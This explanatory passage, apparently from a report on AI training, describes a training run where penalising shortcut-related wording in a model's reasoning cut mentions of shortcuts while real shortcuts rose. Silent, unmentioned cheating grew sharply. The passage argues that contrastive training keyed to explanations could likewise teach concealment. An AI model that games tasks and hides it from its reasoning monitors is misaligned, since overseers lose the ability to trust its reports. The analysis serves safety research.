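Training can also make a fault harder to see without making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well on a task without doing it properly) to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

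During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

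Google used reinforcement learning in this run, not a contrastive loss, so the figures don't show how often contrastive training would have the same effect. It plausibly could if the label function relies on the model's explanations to detect cheating. Suppose two replies to a programming task both cheat, but only one mentions it. A label function that checks the explanation but not the code would mark the reply that mentions the cheating as the negative and the other as the positive. Every update on that pair would then train the model to hide the cheating.
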